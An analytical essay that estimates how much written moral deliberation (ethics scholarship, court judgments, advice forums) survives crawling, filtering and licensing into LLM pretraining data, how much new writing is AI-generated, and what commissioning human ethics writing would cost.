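A philosophy article, a court judgment and a forum thread can all be online and still be missing from a training set. A developer first needs access to them. Software then downloads each page, extracts the text, removes duplicates and discards pages that seem low-quality. The developer decides how often to use the remaining text in training.

Few developers describe these steps in detail. *Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of one large dataset. Essential AI, the company that built it, started with 248.4 billion documents from Common Crawl and kept 23.6 billion, which hold 24 trillion tokens, or about 1,000 per document.

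### Paywalls, licenses and court rulings

Publishers keep many philosophy articles behind paywalls, so a crawler that visits the journal's website often gets only the abstract. Langlais and colleagues describe the same problem for scientific papers in general. Web crawls mostly collect HTML, and a paper's HTML page may contain little more than a summary.

Even a free copy may not come with permission to reuse it. For their own open collection, Langlais and colleagues searched a catalogue of scientific papers and accepted only those in the public domain or under two licenses that allow any use with credit, which excluded papers licensed only for non-commercial use. The license listed for Essential AI's *Essential-Web v1.0* in Amazon's registry of open data doesn't change the licenses of the underlying pages, so a page's presence in a public dataset doesn't show that its author agreed to its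 reuse.

Open collections therefore contain a lot of old text. Langlais and colleagues gathered about 2 trillion tokens, of which 1.1 trillion are in the public domain and 886 billion come from digitized books and periodicals. Recent writing on ethics is much rarer. The Common Pile has 27,518 philosophy papers, which would hold about 520 million tokens if their average length matches that of philosophy papers in the Pile. If nine percent of them concern ethics, as in PhilPapers, the ethics papers hold just under 50 million tokens. Langlais and colleagues also report that recent models such as DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 3 trained on 14 to 36 trillion tokens, far more than any open collection holds.

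American courts began to rule on training with copyrighted books in 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal judge held that training on books was fair use, an exception that allows some uses without permission. The judge also allowed Anthropic to scan printed books it had bought, but not to build a permanent library from pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, another judge ruled for Meta but suggested that authors with better evidence of lost sales could win. Both were trial-court decisions, which do not bind other courts.

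If the reasoning in *Bartz* holds, a large developer could easily afford to collect books on ethics. Suppose a tenth of the 253,000 works under PhilPapers' ethics headings are books. Buying one copy of each at $40 would cost about $1 million, before scanning. Journal articles are harder to collect because universities and publishers usually forbid mass downloading in their contracts, but some publishers sell access. Taylor & Francis, which publishes the *American Journal of Bioethics*, and Wiley, which publishes *Bioethics*, both made agreements with AI companies in 2024.

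American judgments are in the public domain, but the summaries that commercial publishers add to them may not be. In 2025, the judge in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* ruled against a company that had used such summaries to train a legal search tool.

Whether forum threads reach training data depends on the site. Reddit agreed in 2024 to supply its posts to Google and OpenAI, which gives those two companies an advantage over university researchers. Many other sites have also tightened their rules. Langlais and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that terms of service restricted crawling for 45 percent of C4, a widely used set of web pages, and that 5 percent was fully blocked. Restrictions were more common among the best-maintained sources. Crawlers had already copied many of these pages before the rules changed, so the restrictions matter most for new writing.

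### Long files that the crawler cuts off

Common Crawl also stores only the first part of any file above a size limit, which was 1 MiB (about a million bytes) until March 2025 and has been 5 MiB since. The limit rarely affects HTML pages, but it can cut off long PDFs, a format that scholars, courts and committees often use.

Foppiano (2026), in *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text*, measured how much text the limit removes. Foppiano, who works for the Common Crawl Foundation, used 7.9 million PDFs from a single 2021 crawl. Other researchers had downloaded the cut-off files again in full, so he could compare each fragment with the original. The old limit had cut off 23 percent of the documents, but those documents held 63 percent of the text. Three percent of the documents with any text held half of all the text in the collection.

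A cut-off PDF usually loses far more than its last pages, because the file's index is normally at the end and software may not find the remaining pages without it. Foppiano cut the long files at 1 MiB and tried two common programs on them. PDFium failed to open 97 percent of them and recovered 1.4 percent of their text. PyMuPDF rebuilt the index and opened nearly all of them, but 72 percent still yielded no text, and it recovered only 11.4 percent of the text overall. Combined with the 63 percent, these results mean that 55 to 62 percent of the collection's text was lost to anyone relying on the crawl.

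The newer limit of 5 MiB would still cut off 6 percent of these documents, with 30 percent of the text. These figures come from applying the limit to 2021 file sizes, so the loss in a current crawl may differ.

A modern philosophy article will usually fall under the size limit, since the median intact file in Foppiano's collection was only 190 kilobytes. The limit will mainly affect scanned articles, dissertations, whole books and illustrated committee reports. A long scanned judgment could also be cut off, and in a case like *Cruzan* the dissent would go first because it comes last in the file. Forum threads are HTML, so the limit hardly affects them.

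Essential AI extracted its text with a tool for HTML, so its dataset probably contains few PDFs of any length. Developers who want PDFs can download them from the original websites. Foppiano reports that FinePDFs, a collection of about 3 trillion tokens, recovered 53.5 percent of its cut-off files this way. A large developer that wants scholarly writing on ethics can therefore avoid much of this loss if it makes the effort.

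### Duplicates, language and simple rules

Essential AI removed nine in ten of the documents it started with:

| Step | Removed at this step | Documents left |
|---|---|---|
| 101 Common Crawl snapshots | | 248.4 billion |
| Remove exact copies within each snapshot | 32.1% | 168.7 billion |
| Remove exact copies across snapshots | 45.6% | 91.7 billion |
| Remove near-copies within each snapshot | 23.1% | 70.5 billion |
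| Keep only English | 50.8% | 34.8 billion |
| Remove low-quality pages | 32.1% | 23.6 billion |

The total overstates the loss. Almost four fifths of the discarded documents were copies or near-copies, because Common Crawl repeatedly visits the same pages. Of the distinct English documents, 68 percent remained.

The software finds near-copies by comparing the short sequences of words in two documents. If the documents share a fraction *s* of these sequences, the settings that Hojel and colleagues chose detect the pair with probability 1 − (1 − *s*⁹)¹⁴. That is 44 percent for documents that share 70 percent of their sequences, 87 percent at 80 percent, and over 99 percent at 90 percent. The software will usually detect copies of a judgment that several legal websites reproduce with different menus around it, or of a philosophy article that its author posted twice with small corrections. A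 heavily revised draft may remain in the data alongside the final version.

The search for near-copies covers one snapshot at a time, so slightly different versions of a page can survive if Common Crawl collected them in different months. A famous judgment may appear in the final dataset many times, and an obscure one once or not at all.

The language step removes half of the distinct documents, including the opinions of France's ethics committee, responsa in Hebrew and fatwas in Arabic. Simple rules then remove pages that have fewer than 50 words or repeat themselves too much. A bare verdict would be too short on its own, but on a forum it passes the length rule because it shares a page with dozens of other comments.

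Another rule removes any page with more than ten words from a public list of obscenities. The list includes "asshole", so a long thread on r/AmItheAsshole can break the rule just by discussing the forum's standard question. Because the limit is a fixed number rather than a share of the words, the longest discussions are the most likely to be removed. Court judgments that quote threats or abuse can break the rule in the same way. Hojel and colleagues exempted pages of mathematics and code from this rule, but not pages about ethics or law.

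### What quality filters prefer

Most developers then apply a stricter filter, a small model that scores every page. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) studied what two popular filters select. They sorted 200 billion tokens of web text into 24 topics, such as religion, and separately into 24 formats, such as comment sections. They then took the 30 billion tokens that each filter scored highest.

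The FineWeb-Edu filter predicts how educational a larger model would rate a page. The other filter, from a project called DCLM, selects text that resembles its examples, which are mostly conversations with GPT-4. The examples also include posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, according to Hojel and colleagues.

The first three columns of figures below come from Wettig and colleagues. The last two follow from them, given that each filter kept 15 percent of the text overall. The rows overlap because every page has both a topic and a format.

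| Topic or format | Share before filtering | Share after FineWeb-Edu | Share after DCLM | Kept by FineWeb-Edu | Kept by DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% | 54% | 27% |
| Essays and other nonfiction | 6.6% | 13.7% | 11.0% | 31% | 25% |
| Religion | 4.8% | 8.1% | 5.7% | 25% | 18% |
| Crime and law | 3.1% | 2.2% | 3.3% | 11% | 16% |
| Comment sections | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% | 8% | 22% |
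| Social life | 4.8% | 1.3% | 4.4% | 4% | 14% |

Philosophy articles that reach this stage do well under either filter. Results for court judgments are harder to predict, because the "crime and law" topic also includes crime news and lawyers' advertising, which may score quite differently.

The choice of filter matters most for forum threads. A thread about a family quarrel is a comment section by format and social life by topic. If the effects of format and topic multiply, FineWeb-Edu keeps about 2 percent of such text and DCLM about 21 percent. Wettig and colleagues found that topic and format are nearly independent across the web, so multiplying is a reasonable first guess, but they didn't test this combination. On these figures, a developer who switches from one filter to the other changes the supply of everyday moral advice tenfold, probably without intending to.

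How much text reaches training data also depends on how strict the filter is. Hugging Face's *FineWeb* lists two versions of FineWeb-Edu, one with 5.4 trillion tokens and one with 1.3 trillion. The dataset they were filtered from has 15 trillion tokens, according to *fineweb edu*, a page from Hyak, the University of Washington's research computing service. The looser filter therefore keeps 36 percent of the text and the stricter one keeps 9 percent.

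Filters apply mainly to crawled pages. A developer who takes court judgments directly from Harvard's scans, or philosophy papers from PhilArchive, can add them even if a web filter would have rejected them. This is the easier route for a small, valuable source.

### How often the model sees a document

Developers can also give some sources more weight than others. In the Pile, philosophy papers appear twice for every pass over the ordinary web pages, and court opinions appear one and a half times. The philosophy papers still made up less than 0.5% of the training mix.

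Wettig and colleagues chose weights by training 512 very small models on different mixtures of topics and formats, then using the results to predict which mixture would do best on two standard tests. For MMLU, a test made up mostly of academic and professional exam questions, the mixture predicted to do best cut text about social life from 4.8 percent of the total to 0.1 percent and raised academic writing from 2.7 to 16.8 percent. For HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday situations, the mixture predicted to do best raised social life to 6.1 percent. Neither test is mainly about ethics. Choosing weights by a test of moral reasoning might produce yet another mixture, but Wettig and colleagues didn't try one.

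Training also splits long documents into pieces. Wettig and colleagues used pieces of 2,048 tokens, and Hojel and colleagues used 8,192. The average philosophy paper in the Pile has nearly 19,000 tokens, so it would become ten pieces at the shorter length and three at the longer. An objection can end up in one piece and the reply to it in another, so the model never trains on the two together. Developers who train on longer passages avoid most of this, and a typical judgment of 2,000 to 3,000 tokens fits within an 8,192-token piece.

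### A direct count of ethics

The labels in Essential-Web can be used to measure how much ethical writing is on the web. A small model gave every document a subject code from a scheme designed to match library classification, in which 17 stands for ethics. It also rated each document's depth of reasoning as none, basic, intermediate, advanced or exceptional. "Advanced" means several steps of reasoning with thorough analysis and well-developed explanations.

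Hojel and colleagues built a collection of mathematics from these labels with a short filter, and the same approach would work for ethics. It would keep a document if:

- its first or second subject code starts with 17;
- its reasoning is advanced or exceptional;
- it is an article, essay, blog post or discussion, and not an advertisement or a list of links.

People would then have to check the results, because the filter will accept some text it shouldn't and miss some it should accept. The company has released a sample of one trillion tokens, a twenty-fourth of the whole, so the estimate would be:

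stock in tokens = 24 × *T* × *p* ÷ *r*

Here *T* is the number of tokens the filter finds in the sample, *p* is the share of those tokens that careful readers accept as moral deliberation, and *r* is the share of the sample's moral deliberation that the filter finds. To illustrate with invented values, if *T* were 400 million, *p* a quarter and *r* a half, the stock would be 4.8 billion tokens.

Nobody seems to have published the real value of *T*, or even the size of the ethics category. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, Essential AI's staff described the planned sample as random and divided by subject. The sample's description, Essential AI's *Essential-Web*, lists a separate folder for each subject code but gives no sizes. The company's list of related releases, *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), includes ready-made collections for mathematics, code, medicine and science,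 but none for ethics. Hojel and colleagues count 156 documents on philosophy and psychology in a test set of 871, but they chose that set to favor certain subjects, so the count doesn't show how common these subjects are on the web as a whole. The sample is public, so anyone with enough storage could download the folder for code 17 and count its documents.

The labels are fairly reliable by the standards of such work. Hojel and colleagues measure agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model that supplied their training labels scored 0.81 against two stronger models for subjects at this level of detail, and 0.67 for depth of reasoning. Six people who labeled 1,150 documents agreed with one another less, averaging roughly 0.4 to 0.5 across four kinds of label. Readers asked to judge moral deliberation would probably agree no more closely, so *p* would be uncertain too.

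A harder problem is that the labels don't quite measure careful moral reasoning. A pamphlet that argues thoroughly for one side could rate as advanced, while a short, careful reply like the one about the caretaker might rate as intermediate. Subject codes also follow a document's main topic, so *Cruzan* belongs under law, and a thread about a family quarrel probably belongs under social sciences or psychology. The second subject code would catch some of these, but the filter would still count writing about ethics much more reliably than moral deliberation in documents on other subjects.

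### Adding up the sources

Until someone makes that count, the best available total is the sum of the estimates for separate sources. The table gives moral deliberation in billions of tokens, counting whole works and not just the passages of moral argument. Except in the two rows explained below, the low and high figures are the earlier estimates for each source, and the central figure is roughly their geometric mean, which suits ranges this wide.

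The table's estimates for old library books and hospital notes depend on the further assumption that between a tenth and a half of the text qualifies. These shares apply to 1.4 to 2.8 billion tokens of ethics for the books and 1 to 3 billion tokens for the hospital notes.

| Source | Before access limits (low / central / high) | Share accessible | After access limits (low / central / high) |
|---|---|---|---|
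| Scholarly ethics | 0.30 / 0.80 / 2.0 | 10 / 25 / 50% | 0.03 / 0.20 / 1.0 |
| Ethics in old library books | 0.14 / 0.45 / 1.4 | 90% | 0.13 / 0.40 / 1.3 |
| American judgments | 0.60 / 1.6 / 4.5 | 80 / 90 / 100% | 0.48 / 1.4 / 4.5 |
| Committees, boards and religious authorities | 0.04 / 0.08 / 0.18 | 30 / 50 / 80% | 0.01 / 0.04 / 0.14 |
| Hospital ethics notes | 0.10 / 0.40 / 1.5 | 0% | 0 |
| Advice columns and forums | 0.15 / 0.55 / 2.1 | 20 / 50 / 90% | 0.03 / 0.28 / 1.9 |
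| Total | 1.3 / 3.9 / 11.7 | | 0.7 / 2.4 / 8.8 |

The accessible shares are also assumptions. The lowest share for scholarly ethics is close to the 13 percent of PhilPapers entries with a free preprint, and the highest applies to a developer that buys books and licenses some journals. For forums, the low figure applies to a developer without a Reddit agreement, and the high figure to one with full access. None of the figures accounts for quality filters, which could remove most of the accessible forum text.

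The errors in these estimates mostly won't cancel out, because someone who is strict about philosophy articles will also be strict about judgments and forum threads. Adding all the low figures together therefore exaggerates the uncertainty less than it would if the estimates were independent.

If the distinct public text behind Epoch AI's estimate comes to 100 trillion tokens, the central total of 3.9 billion tokens is about one in 26,000 of it, and the accessible 2.4 billion tokens are about one in 42,000. Most of the sources are in English, so Essential-Web's 24 trillion English tokens are perhaps a fairer comparison. The accessible tokens equal one in 10,000 of those, with a range from one in 34,000 to one in 2,700.

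The totals in the table depend less on access than on how strictly one applies the four conditions. Access limits reduce the central total by about 40 percent, while the high total is nine times the low one, mostly because it counts more of the writing as meeting the conditions. If every document from these sources counted, including routine rulings and one-line verdicts, the total before access limits would be roughly 40 to 90 billion tokens.

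The most important assumption, however, is that other kinds of writing contribute nothing. Besides private messages, the table leaves out blogs, sermons, newspaper essays and novels, which developers can use. Personal blogs made up 22.9 percent of the web text that Wettig and colleagues sorted, and professional nonfiction, such as essays and memoirs, made up another 6.6 percent. If Essential-Web has the same proportions, these two formats hold about 7 trillion tokens. If one token in a thousand belongs to moral deliberation, they would add 7 billion tokens, nearly three times the central estimate of what is accessible. If one in a hundred does, they would add 70 billion, and moral deliberation would still be only about 0.3 percent of the dataset. Nobody seems to have measured which rate is closer, but reading 1,000 randomly chosen blog posts and essays would give a good idea, since about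 one would qualify at the lower rate and about ten at the higher.

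## Where new human writing will come from

People wrote nearly all text from before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, but it is harder to be sure who wrote newer text. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran an AI detector on a random sample of 10,000 English web pages from July 2026. It found significant signs of AI writing or heavy AI editing on 10 percent of the pages, and on more than a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. Existing moral writing is therefore mostly human, but an unknown share of new moral writing is not. AI companies can also add to the supply of human writing by paying people to write.

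### AI-written text on Reddit

r/AmItheAsshole gains more than twice as many tokens a year as all of scholarly ethics, so it matters who writes them. The largest study of AI text on Reddit is cautious by design. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, collected 38 million comments and 4 million posts from 51 large forums between January 2022 and December 2024. They kept only texts of at least 250 tokens, which left about a quarter of the comments, and counted a text as machine-written only if their detector put the probability at 99 percent or more.

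By that standard, AI comments were rare almost everywhere. The highest monthly share in any forum was 8.5 percent, on r/teenagers in February 2023, and that may be partly error, since the detector also flagged comments posted there before ChatGPT existed. No forum in the "discussion" group, which includes r/politics, went above 1.3 percent. AI posts were a little more common. On r/changemyview, where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion, their share reached 3.5 percent in the third quarter of 2024.

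Reddit moderators' own guesses, which Wired reported in December 2025, are much higher, but they cover all content that AI has made or reworked, including posts that someone wrote and then asked a chatbot to tidy up. The guesses may also cover more than text. Some moderators interviewed for *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman, 2023) used "AI-generated content" to mean images, and others used it to mean posts by automated accounts.

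La Cava and colleagues probably undercounted machine-written comments. Lowering their threshold from 99 to 95 percent doubles the estimate, and their detector performs poorly on comments. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, tested the same detector on replies that four language models had written to real Reddit posts. It scored a machine-written reply as more machine-like than a human one 79 percent of the time for GPT-4o, but only 55 to 66 percent of the time for the other three models, where guessing would achieve 50 percent. La Cava and colleagues used longer comments, which are easier to judge, but their detector must still have missed many machine-written ones.

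Moderators, on the other hand, may overestimate how much writing is AI-generated. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) follows a forum whose members try to tell real media from AI-generated media. The odds that they would mistake something real for AI rose by about 16 percent a month. The forum doesn't deal mainly with prose, but moderators who read suspicious posts all day could easily become more prone to the same mistake.

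In a newer analysis, Pangram, which sells an AI detector, checked about a million posts that users of its browser extension came across on five sites over two months. According to 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*, roughly one in ten of the longer Reddit posts was AI-written. PPC Land's *LinkedIn carries 62% of flagged AI content, Pangram data shows* gives a more useful breakdown: 11.6 percent of top-level Reddit posts were AI-written, but 98.1 percent of replies were human. Pangram's chief executive thinks the true share of AI text is higher, because people who install an AI detector are likely to block accounts that post it.

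The replies on an advice forum are the most useful part for someone collecting moral deliberation, and they are probably cleaner than the posts. People can reason honestly even when the story they are answering is invented. Votes won't help filter out the invented stories, though. On r/AITAH, a forum much like r/AmItheAsshole, La Cava and colleagues found four quarters in which AI posts and human posts scored differently, and on average the AI posts scored slightly higher.

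### AI in scholarly writing

*How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?*, a guest post on Daily Nous, reports that philosophers too seem to have started to make "substantial use" of AI in their papers. The closest field with exact figures is law. Julian Nyarko ran Pangram's AI detector on articles in the top law reviews, and the philosophy blog Leiter Reports quotes his results in *How often is AI being used to write (some or all of)* (2026). Only 9 of the 273 articles from 2025 showed any sign of AI, and AI seemed to have written more than 5 percent of the words in only 5 of them.

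The share is much higher in the sciences. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) reports that in computer science the same detector flagged 23 percent of ordinary preprints and 43 percent of literature reviews in 2025, up from 3 and 7 percent two years earlier. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) estimates that 12 percent of journal articles across all fields were LLM-assisted in 2024. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) gives a higher estimate, based on full papers from four publishers, of 12 percent in 2023 and 57 percent in 2025.

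These are shares of papers with signs of AI, not of words that AI wrote. A philosopher who is unsure of her English may work out an argument alone and then ask a model to correct the prose. A detector might flag her paper, but the moral reasoning is still hers. In a survey of 2,021 researchers in early 2024, 18 percent used AI to translate text, 17 percent to proofread drafts, and 16 percent to put drafts together, which is the only one of these uses that gives much cause for concern here.

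Journals also reject a lot of AI text before anyone can train on it. NeurIPS (2026), a machine-learning conference, ran an AI-text detector on 969 submissions to its track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting an experiment. The detector flagged every stretch of text in 28 percent of them. At another conference, it had flagged 1 percent of accepted papers. In Daily Nous' *A Scene from the AI Flooding of Academic Journals*, Udo Schuklenk, an editor of *Bioethics*, describes a batch of machine-written submissions with false university affiliations. Little in them made sense, and he suspected that someone was testing the journal's defenses.

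Rejections may not limit the growth in submissions for long. *Is Growth Always Good News?* (Dahl, 2026) reports that journals on one large submission platform received 33 percent more manuscripts in early 2026 than a year before. Real Nous' *Time for Slow Philosophy* discusses data in which heavily AI-written manuscripts were a third as likely as others to be invited to revise and resubmit. An author who can produce more than three times as many papers with AI would still get more of these invitations. Rules against undisclosed AI use don't seem to change this. He and Bu (2026) analyzed 5.2 million papers in 5,114 journals and reached the conclusion in their title, *Academic Journals’ AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*.

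Scholars of ethics add 50 to 190 million tokens each year. AI has written or edited only about 3 percent of that text if philosophy resembles the law reviews, and about a quarter if it resembles computer science. The tone of the Daily Nous post suggests that philosophy lies somewhere in between.

### How often detectors are wrong

Pangram's chief executive told 404 Media that its detector wrongly flags about one human text in 10,000 as AI-written, and NeurIPS cites audits that found a rate below one in 1,000. But when Bestvater and colleagues ran an open version of the detector on a sample of .com pages from January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT, it flagged 1.1 percent of them. Nearly all of those must be mistakes or text from older, cruder software.

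Most replies on a forum are human, so a detector that wrongly flags only 1 percent of human replies can still be wrong about a large share of the replies it flags. Suppose that 19 of 1,000 replies are AI-written, as in Pangram's Reddit data, and that the detector catches 80 percent of those. It will correctly flag about 15 replies and wrongly flag about 10, so two in five of the flagged replies are human. A developer who deletes everything flagged loses only 1 percent of the human writing. A moderator who bans people over flagged replies does more damage, because many of those people wrote their replies themselves.

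Detectors make more mistakes on some people's writing than on others'. Ibrahim and Zaki cite evidence that detectors are biased against people who write English as a second language. In *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), an older detector flagged 1.9 percent of posts by people who were probably autistic and 1.5 percent of posts by other Reddit users. The early web samples suggest that careful, formal prose is not flagged more often, even though AI models favor the long dashes and tidy lists that academics use. In January 2021 the detector flagged only 0.6 percent of .edu pages, about half the rate for .com pages.

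### Whether people still ask in public

Someone who takes a dilemma to a chatbot may never post it on a forum, and then nobody writes the replies. The best measurement so far finds no drop in forum posts about practical questions. Ibrahim and Zaki compared monthly posts in 26 Reddit forums that give information, such as r/legaladvice, with those in 90 hobby forums, such as r/knitting, for which a chatbot is a poor substitute. Between the winter before ChatGPT's release and the winter after it, posts in the first group rose by 5.1 percent relative to the second. The margin of error rules out a relative fall larger than 3.4 percent.

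Earlier studies had found declines. Gao and Hahn, for example, reported a drop of about 8 percent in 17 Reddit advice communities compared with a year earlier. To see what such comparisons can produce by chance, Ibrahim and Zaki repeated their own analysis for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed. They found that posting trends in different kinds of forum were already diverging quickly. Forums for idle curiosity, such as r/explainlikeimfive, lost 18 percent of their posts after ChatGPT's release, but they had already been losing 18 percent a year for at least five years.

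Moral dilemmas are closer to a third group in the study, 29 personal support forums including r/relationship_advice and r/confession. Posts there fell by 1.8 percent relative to the hobby forums, with a margin of error from an 8 percent fall to a 5 percent rise. In earlier years this group had usually grown by about 11 percent, so its growth may have slowed. But its yearly change had also ranged from a 17 percent fall to a 27 percent rise before chatbots could have affected it, and Ibrahim and Zaki sensibly draw no conclusion from the change.

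The study's main comparison ends in May 2023, when far fewer people used chatbots. By 2024–25 the information forums had gained 24 percent relative to the hobby forums, but by then Google had changed how it displays Reddit, and AI wrote some of the new posts. The study doesn't include r/AmItheAsshole, where activity seems to have fallen by about half between 2022–23 and August 2026. Chatbots may have caused some of this, but the two figures come from different counts, and forums can lose traffic for many other reasons.

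### Philosophers at AI companies

In June 2026 The Economist reported that large AI companies were hiring philosophers. Benjamin Sutherland, who wrote the article, said on NPR in July that he could not get good numbers on how many had been hired, but thought they held fairly senior positions (transcript in Arizona Public Radio's *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers to help develop their models*, 2026). The philosophers write the "constitutions" that describe how a model should behave, as well as what Google calls its AI Principles. Some of their work is meant to improve models' reasoning in general. Northeastern University's *Why big AI labs are hiring so many philosophers* mentions training models in the Socratic method, in which a questioner feigns ignorance and asks a series of questions to expose contradictions.

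The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* names three philosophers at these firms: Amanda Askell at Anthropic, and Iason Gabriel and Henry Shevlin at Google DeepMind. It also repeats OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's claim that "hundreds of moral philosophers" worked on the rules for ChatGPT. That is hard to reconcile with *Why Big AI is hiring philosophers to tackle the ethics gap*, in which Liang says OpenAI treats safety largely as an engineering problem. Perhaps most of the philosophers Altman counted only answered a few questions and kept their university jobs.

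The philosopher Luciano Floridi told The Economist that philosophy departments were "haemorrhaging" staff. Leiter Reports' *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers* (2026) dismisses this as "obviously nonsense", because there are still far more people with philosophy doctorates than jobs for them. If so, AI companies' hiring takes little away from academic ethics, and a company that wanted to commission moral writing would find plenty of applicants.

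Many people doubt the companies' motives. The Week describes a fear of "ethics-washing", in which a company hires philosophers mainly to look responsible, and a worry that philosophical research will become an extension of marketing. InternetUA's *Етика за мільйони* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Economist article, adds that the companies may want to look responsible to regulators. Oisín Keohane, a philosopher at Dundee, is less suspicious of the companies than of how philosophy is sold. In University of Dundee's *From Dundee to Claude’s constitution* (2026), he says anyone who sells philosophy as a guarantee is overselling it, but also points out that Anthropic refused to let the US government use its model for mass domestic surveillance of Americans.

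A company's constitution adds little to the supply of moral deliberation because it is a single document and much of it consists of rules. The company's philosophers could write thousands of worked cases instead, but the company might well keep these private, and its employees would have good reason to avoid cases in which the company is at fault.

### What commissioned writing would cost

Suppose a company wants 10 million tokens of new moral deliberation, or 7.5 million words. If ethicists write 500 words an hour and charge $100 an hour, the work takes 15,000 hours and costs $1.5 million.

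Both rates are guesses. The only reported pay is The Week's mention of "six-figure salaries", which works out to about $50 to $500 an hour for a 2,000-hour year. The speed is more doubtful, because 500 words an hour is a good pace for someone who already knows what to say, and careful moral reasoning consists largely of working that out. The table also includes two slower assumptions, a columnist who writes 1,000 words in an eight-hour day and a scholar who spends 1,000 hours a year on research and publishes two 8,000-word articles.

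| Pace | Words per hour | Hours for 10 million tokens | Cost at $50 an hour | Cost at $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast drafting | 500 | 15,000 | $0.75 million | $1.5 million |
| Columnist | 125 | 60,000 | $3 million | $6 million |
| Scholar | 16 | 470,000 | $23 million | $47 million |

The columnist's pace seems the most realistic for the kind of reply the caretaker received. Even at the scholar's pace, the work would cost about 3 percent of the *Bartz* settlement.

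Nobody seems to have counted the world's trained ethicists, but we can estimate their number roughly from their publications. If 5,000 to 10,000 new works appear each year and a typical author publishes one or two, between 2,500 and 10,000 people write them. With 5,000 writers, the job would take each of them 3 hours at the fast pace, 12 at the columnist's and 94 at the scholar's.

A company that placed a much larger order would run out of writers before it ran out of money. The central estimate of accessible moral deliberation is 2.4 billion tokens. To match that in one year at the columnist's pace, the company would need 7,200 full-time writers and $1.4 billion. Probably fewer than 7,200 ethicists currently publish, and nearly all of them have other jobs. The company could also hire judges, nurses, clergy and good advice columnists, who might write better about ordinary life.

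Existing text is far cheaper than commissioned text. Ten million tokens is about 83 books of 90,000 words, which would cost $3,300 at $40 each. Commissioning makes sense mainly for cases that existing writing neglects, such as the man who never visits his dying brother, or for hospital cases that keep all the awkward facts. Bare verdicts are also cheap to commission. At one minute each, 15,000 hours of work would produce 900,000 of them, about half as many as Delphi's training set contained, and they would include as little reasoning as Delphi's did.

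The company would also have to make sure that the writing it paid for was human. A writer on a fixed fee per word could earn several times as much by letting a chatbot draft the answers, and a detector would miss some of those drafts and wrongly flag some honest writers' work. One remedy is to have each writer spend ten minutes explaining every 1,000-word piece to an examiner. The interviews would take 2,500 hours of writers' and examiners' time combined, about 4 percent of the time the columnists would need to write the pieces.

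## Whether rarity in pretraining limits what a model learns about values

Buying or commissioning more moral writing is worthwhile only if models learn something from it that they would otherwise miss. A model might learn moral reasoning from the few documents that contain it, as it learns an obscure fact, or from nearly all of its training data, as it learns grammar. Researchers have closely measured how models learn obscure facts.

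### How models learn rare facts

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted how many training documents were relevant to each of thousands of trivia questions. For a question about where Dante was born, they looked for documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, got about 25 percent of questions right when there were ten relevant documents and more than 55 percent when there were 10,000. People given the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, so the model's low scores on those questions weren't simply due to their being harder.

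To test whether the documents caused the difference, the researchers trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had lost many documents. Larger models knew more rare facts, but the trend implied that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to do well on them. That extrapolation is old, but *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews later work and finds persistent failures on rare, specialized and cultural knowledge.

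Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies so they could control how often each fact appeared. They call each appearance an exposure. Models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter after 1,000 exposures per fact, and about 1 bit after 100. A single epoch can contain many exposures to the same fact, since one pass over Wikipedia may include a thousand mentions of the capital of the United States.

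Junk text made rare facts much harder to learn. When seven of every eight training tokens were junk, the models' capacity for facts with 100 exposures fell by a factor of 20. Putting a special marker at the start of every useful passage reduced the loss to a factor of 2. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the marker to a web address such as wikipedia.org, and a developer could label text from a philosophy archive in the same way. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports that models learned little from a small, fact-rich dataset until its share of the training mix passed a threshold, after which accuracy rose quickly.

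By these standards, moral deliberation is not a rare kind of text. The central estimate of 2.4 billion accessible tokens equals a million documents of 2,400 tokens each. A particular moral problem can still be very rare. Perhaps a few dozen documents discuss whether to test a fetus for Huntington's disease when the result could reveal that the father has it too. But a model may not need documents about that exact case if it can combine what it has learned about genetics and about privacy. Experiments on birthplaces and birthdays don't test that ability.

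### How far repetition can replace new text

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to measure what a second or later pass over the same text is worth. They measured loss, which is lower when a model is better at predicting text it hasn't seen. A model trained four times on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than one trained once on 178 billion different tokens. Further repetition helped less and less, and after about 16 epochs it added very little. Their formula for the value of repeated text is:

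*D′* = *U* + *U* × *R\** × (1 − e^(−*R*/*R\**))

Here *U* is the number of unique tokens, *R* is the number of passes after the first, and *D′* is the amount of new text that would be as useful as the repeated data. In the paper's experiments, the constant *R\** was about 15, so repetition can make a dataset at most as useful as about 16 times as much new text.

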